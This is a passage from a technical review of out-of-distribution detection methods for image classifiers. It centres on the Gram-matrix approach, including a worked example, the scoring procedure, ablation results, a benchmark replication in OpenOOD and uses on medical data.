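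The 2024 experiments used length-normalized features from a ResNet-34. The table gives FPR95, with "middle" for OOD sets of intermediate difficulty:

| Training set | Model | Near | Middle | Far | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mixture only | 51.8% | 46.8% | 7.0% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Network only | 44.5% | 33.5% | 15.7% | 31.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 47.5% | 41.0% | 8.7% | 32.4% |
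| CIFAR-100 | Mixture only | 84.2% | 86.2% | 28.3% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Network only | 80.9% | 85.3% | 63.0% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Both | 82.9% | 85.2% | 27.0% | 65.0% |

The correction lowered average FPR95 by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100. Without the mixture, the network did slightly better on CIFAR-10 but failed on many far-OOD images in the CIFAR-100 tests that the mixture detected. Lafon and colleagues attribute these failures to the difficulty of drawing artificial vectors from every cluster when the network has to learn the whole density alone. The mixture covers all the clusters from the start, and its density always decreases far from the training data.

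The small gains suggest that the Gaussian shape was not the main obstacle on these networks, at least once the features had been normalized, although a limited correction may also have missed part of the misfit. The 2024 paper has no ImageNet results. Lafon and colleagues tested HEAT on ImageNet in 2023 and reported state-of-the-art detection, but HEAT combines the corrected mixture score with two other corrected scores, one based on the classifier's class scores and the other on the standard deviation of each feature across the image. Its results therefore don't show how well the corrected mixture works alone.

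## Gram-matrix statistics as an alternative to a Gaussian fit

Unlike the corrections discussed so far, the method in Sastry and Oore's *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (2019) does not use a Gaussian. It records the range of values that statistics from Gram matrices take in each class, then measures how far a new input's values fall outside those ranges. Researchers had earlier used Gram matrices to copy the style of one picture onto another, because the matrices capture textures and patterns.

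### The Gram matrix of one image

A convolutional layer outputs several channels. Each channel is a grid of activations showing how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. Let $F$ be the matrix with one row per channel and one column per position. The layer's Gram matrix is $G = FF^{\top}$. To get the entry for two channels, multiply their activations at each position and add up the products. With two channels and three positions, for example,

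$$F=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0\\0&1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}5&2\\2&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries, 5 and 10, measure the total activity of each channel. The off-diagonal entry is 2 because the second position is the only one where both channels are active, and their product there is 2 × 1. If the second row were (3, 1, 0), the diagonal would stay the same but the off-diagonal entry would rise to 5, because both channels would be active at the same positions.

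In many convolutional networks, the penultimate feature vector is the average of each channel over all positions. These averages are 1 and 4/3 in both versions of the example, so a Mahalanobis detector using them could not distinguish the two versions. The Gram matrix records which patterns occur together but not where, because shuffling the columns of $F$ leaves it unchanged.

A Gram matrix resembles a covariance matrix, but it sums over positions within a single image and does not subtract a mean. The shared covariance records how features vary from one image to another. Each image has its own Gram matrix at every layer, and the detector treats the entries as a new set of features.

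### From matrices to a score

Sastry and Oore also compute higher-order Gram matrices, which give more weight to strong activations. The entry of order $p$ for channels $i$ and $j$ is

$$G^{(p)}_{ij}=\Bigl(\sum_k (F_{ik}F_{jk})^p\Bigr)^{1/p},$$

where $k$ runs over positions. Order 1 is the ordinary Gram matrix. If no activation is negative, the entry approaches the largest single product as $p$ grows. In the example, the order-10 matrix is almost exactly 4 and 9 on the diagonal and 2 elsewhere.

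They added the higher orders after finding that OOD images could escape detection through many tiny activations that added up to an ordinary value. Suppose two channels both have an activation of 0.2 at 100 positions. Their first-order entry is 4, the same as if both had an activation of 2 at a single position. At order 10, the entry is about 0.06 in the first case and still 4 in the second.

The full method works as follows:

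1. Run the training images through the network and group them by predicted class.
2. For each class, layer and order from 1 to 10, record the smallest value $m$ and the largest value $M$ of every entry.
3. For a new image, find the predicted class and compare each entry $v$ with that class's range. The deviation is

$$\delta(v)=\begin{cases}0 & m\le v\le M\\ (m-v)/|m| & v<m\\ (v-M)/|M| & v>M.\end{cases}$$

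4. Add up the deviations within each layer.
5. Divide each layer's total by its average over held-out in-distribution images, then add the results across layers.
6. Reject the image if the sum exceeds the usual 95% threshold.

If an entry ranges from 2 to 8 in training, a value of 5 adds nothing, 10 adds 0.25 and 1 adds 0.5. The division in step 5 keeps layers with large deviations from dominating the score. Suppose familiar images have an average total of 0.5 at one layer and 20 at another. If an image has totals of 5 and 22, its total at the first layer is ten times the average, but its raw sum of 27 is not far above the average of 20.5. After division, it scores 11.1, compared with an average of 2.

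Storing every range would take a lot of memory. For a layer with 2,048 channels, the Gram matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, so ten orders and 1,000 classes would require about 42 billion minima and maxima. Sastry and Oore therefore sum each row of the matrix and record the range of the row sums, which cuts the number to about 41 million. They report that this changed their results by less than 0.5%, and they use row sums for their main results.

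### Ranges instead of a distribution

The Gram-matrix method doesn't assume that features are Gaussian, and it needs no matrix inverse, so it avoids the noisy small eigenvalues that harm the Mahalanobis distance. If a class has $n$ training images, a new image from the same distribution has a probability of $2/(n+1)$ of falling outside the training range of any given Gram-matrix entry, because its value is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$. This holds for every continuous distribution, however heavy its tails. The probability is 0.04% with the 5,000 training images of a CIFAR-10 class, but one in three with five images, so the method doesn't work well for very small training sets. Real rates may be somewhat higher, because the network was trained on the same images that set the ranges.

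However, each range depends only on the two most extreme training images, so a single mislabelled photograph can widen it a lot. The method also assumes that checking entries one at a time is enough. Suppose two entries have the values (8, 8), (2, 2), (6, 4) and (4, 6) in four training images. This is the pattern of class A in the first section, moved to a mean of (5, 5).

| New values | Range deviation | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
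|---|---|---|
| (7, 3) | 0 | 8 |
| (9, 9) | 0.25 | 3.56 |

Both entries range from 2 to 8, so (7, 3) passes the range test. But the two entries tend to rise and fall together, and no training image has one so high while the other is so low. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this correlation and ranks the two points in the opposite order. Gram matrices capture some joint behaviour, because each off-diagonal entry involves two channels, but the range test ignores relationships between entries.

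### The original experiments

Sastry and Oore used the ResNet and DenseNet classifiers that Lee and colleagues had released. They compared their Gram method, which used no OOD examples, with the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector. The Mahalanobis detector had an advantage because its settings were tuned on samples from each OOD set. The table gives FPR95 for the ResNet and includes two versions of LSUN, one made by shrinking whole photographs and the other by cropping them.

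| Training set | OOD set | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | 50.2% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, cropped | 51.4% | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 49.5% | 12.2% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 66.7% | 58.4% | 67.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, resized | 81.2% | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, cropped | 81.3% | 35.2% | 35.2% |
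| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.7% | 8.1% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.9% | 79.8% | 87.8% |

Sastry and Oore report that the Gram method beat all its competitors in 15 of 24 main comparisons, roughly tied in six and came second in three. Those 24 exclude the comparisons between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the method did no better than the maximum softmax probability. They acknowledge this weakness and say the method does not work well when detection needs a fine-grained estimate.

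Because the method needs no OOD examples, it can also be used to search for things nobody has seen before. Marianer, Poznanski and Prochaska used it this way in *A semi-supervised Machine Learning search for never-seen Gravitational-Wave sources* (2020). They trained a network on 20 classes of signal from the LIGO detectors, mostly kinds of noise, and looked for signals that fitted none of the classes. They searched about 13% of the data from LIGO's first two observing runs and found no candidates for a new kind of source.

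### Which parts of the method matter

Sastry and Oore also tested variants of their method. One replaces the range with a mean and variance for each entry, which amounts to applying the Mahalanobis distance with the diagonal covariance estimator to Gram entries. The table shows FPR95 averaged over the 24 main comparisons, with and without dividing by the average deviation of each layer:

| Entries used | Range, divided | Mean and variance, divided | Range, undivided | Mean and variance, undivided |
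|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal only | 4.6% | 13.4% | 12.1% | 22.7% |
| Off-diagonal only | 4.4% | 9.9% | 9.6% | 16.3% |
| All | 4.3% | 10.1% | 9.6% | 16.7% |

Switching from mean and variance to ranges more than halved the error. Sastry and Oore explain that the Gram-matrix entries are not strictly Gaussian, so the Gaussian score also gives some familiar images a low probability. The comparison doesn't show that ranges would beat a full covariance matrix, because the mean-and-variance version ignores correlations too.

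The relationships between channels mattered surprisingly little. With ranges, the diagonal alone, which measures only how active each channel is, gave an FPR95 of 4.6%, against 4.3% for the whole matrix. Most of the method's success on these tests therefore came from the ranges, the use of many layers and the division by layer.

Higher orders improved detection in 24 of 28 cases, and most of the gain came by about order 4. The exceptions included both networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, where higher orders made detection worse. Early layers were much more informative than late ones.

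The importance of early layers helps explain the weakness on similar datasets. Early layers respond mainly to simple patterns such as edges and textures. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection of small photographs, so these patterns hardly differ between them, even though the images show different things. The range test may also discard useful information, because it treats every value inside the range as equally normal. The mean-and-variance version had a higher AUROC in three of the four comparisons between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, by up to 4.5 points.

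### A much weaker result in OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues later tested the Gram method in OpenOOD v1.5, on ResNet-18s for the three smaller training sets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K. The table gives AUROC for near-OOD and far-OOD images:

| Training set | Gram | Mahalanobis, penultimate layer | Mahalanobis, several layers | Maximum softmax probability |
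|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.7 / 71.7% | 84.2 / 89.7% | 60.4 / 73.9% | 88.0 / 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.7 / 73.4% | 58.7 / 69.4% | 46.3 / 66.0% | 80.3 / 77.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | 67.7 / 71.2% | 61.9 / 74.7% | 54.3 / 69.3% | 83.3 / 90.1% |
| ImageNet-1K | 61.7 / 79.7% | 55.4 / 74.3% | 49.7 / 67.5% | 76.0 / 85.2% |

The Gram method beat the penultimate-layer Mahalanobis detector on ImageNet-1K, but that detector does poorly on this ResNet-50. The maximum softmax probability beat both on every training set. The Gram results on CIFAR-10 also varied more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points on near-OOD images versus 0.3 for the maximum softmax probability.

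Part of the difference from the original results comes from the choice of test images. Zhang and colleagues left out the resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet because their obvious artifacts make detection trivial. The original results support that decision. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the Gram method's FPR95 was 3.4% on resized LSUN images but 35.2% on cropped ones, while the maximum softmax probability did equally badly on both. Artifacts probably explain much of this gap, but they may not explain all of it, because cropping also changes what an image shows.

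Different test images can't easily explain the whole difference, though, because both evaluations included SVHN. On SVHN, Sastry and Oore reported AUROC of at least 99% for three different networks trained on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues' far-OOD figure of 71.7% is an average over SVHN, MNIST, Textures and Places365 (photographs of scenes). If their version had also reached 99% on SVHN, its average on the other three would have been only about 63%. That seems unlikely, since Sastry and Oore reported an FPR95 of 14.7% on Textures for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

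The networks and their training differed between the studies, and the implementations may have differed too. In pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gram*, the user chooses which layers and orders to include, so two benchmarks can test quite different detectors under the same name. The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector, which also uses earlier layers, did about as badly as the Gram method on CIFAR-10. This suggests that the earlier layers, rather than Gram matrices, cause at least some of the problem. Rerunning Sastry and Oore's own code on the OpenOOD networks would help separate these causes.

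### Medical data and first-order matrices

The Gram method has done better on medical data. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla et al., 2021) tested it on classifiers for skin lesions, lung sounds and the movements of people with Parkinson's disease. On clearly unrelated inputs, such as faces given to the skin classifier, both the Gram and Mahalanobis detectors had an AUROC above 98%. On skin lesions from another collection, the Gram method reached 81.1% and Mahalanobis 58.2%. On lung sounds from a different stethoscope, Mahalanobis was slightly ahead, 86.3% to 83.8%.

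Pacheco, Sastry and colleagues (2020) found in *On Out-of-Distribution Detection Algorithms With Deep Neural Skin Cancer Classifiers* that the higher-order matrices are unnecessary for skin images. Their adaptation uses only first-order matrices from activation layers and rescales the values in each matrix to run from 0 to 1. The rescaling removes the overall strength of the activations. If every activation doubles, every first-order entry quadruples, including the smallest and largest, so the rescaled values stay the same. Length normalization has much the same effect on a feature vector.

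Pacheco and colleagues tested four networks on six OOD sets, including healthy skin, ImageNet photographs and microscope images of bowel tissue. Averaged over the 24 combinations, FPR95 was 21.4% for Mahalanobis, 12.4% for the original Gram method and 9.9% for the adaptation. The adaptation changed several things at once, so its gain can't be attributed to dropping the higher orders, but they were clearly unnecessary. On a harder test, which used skin conditions missing from the training classes, AUROC was 52–56% for Mahalanobis, 67–70% for the original Gram method and 69–70% for the adaptation, so even the better detectors missed many unfamiliar conditions.

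The Gram method's lead over Mahalanobis on the six OOD sets depends on how the Mahalanobis detector is set up. *A Multi-Scale Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermoscopic Images* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used the same four networks and the same kinds of OOD images, and reported an average FPR95 of 8.1% for Mahalanobis and 9.4% for the first-order Gram method with very large activations capped. Pacheco and colleagues call their Mahalanobis version "unbiased", which probably means that they didn't tune it on the OOD sets used for testing. If Huang and colleagues did, that would explain their much better Mahalanobis results.
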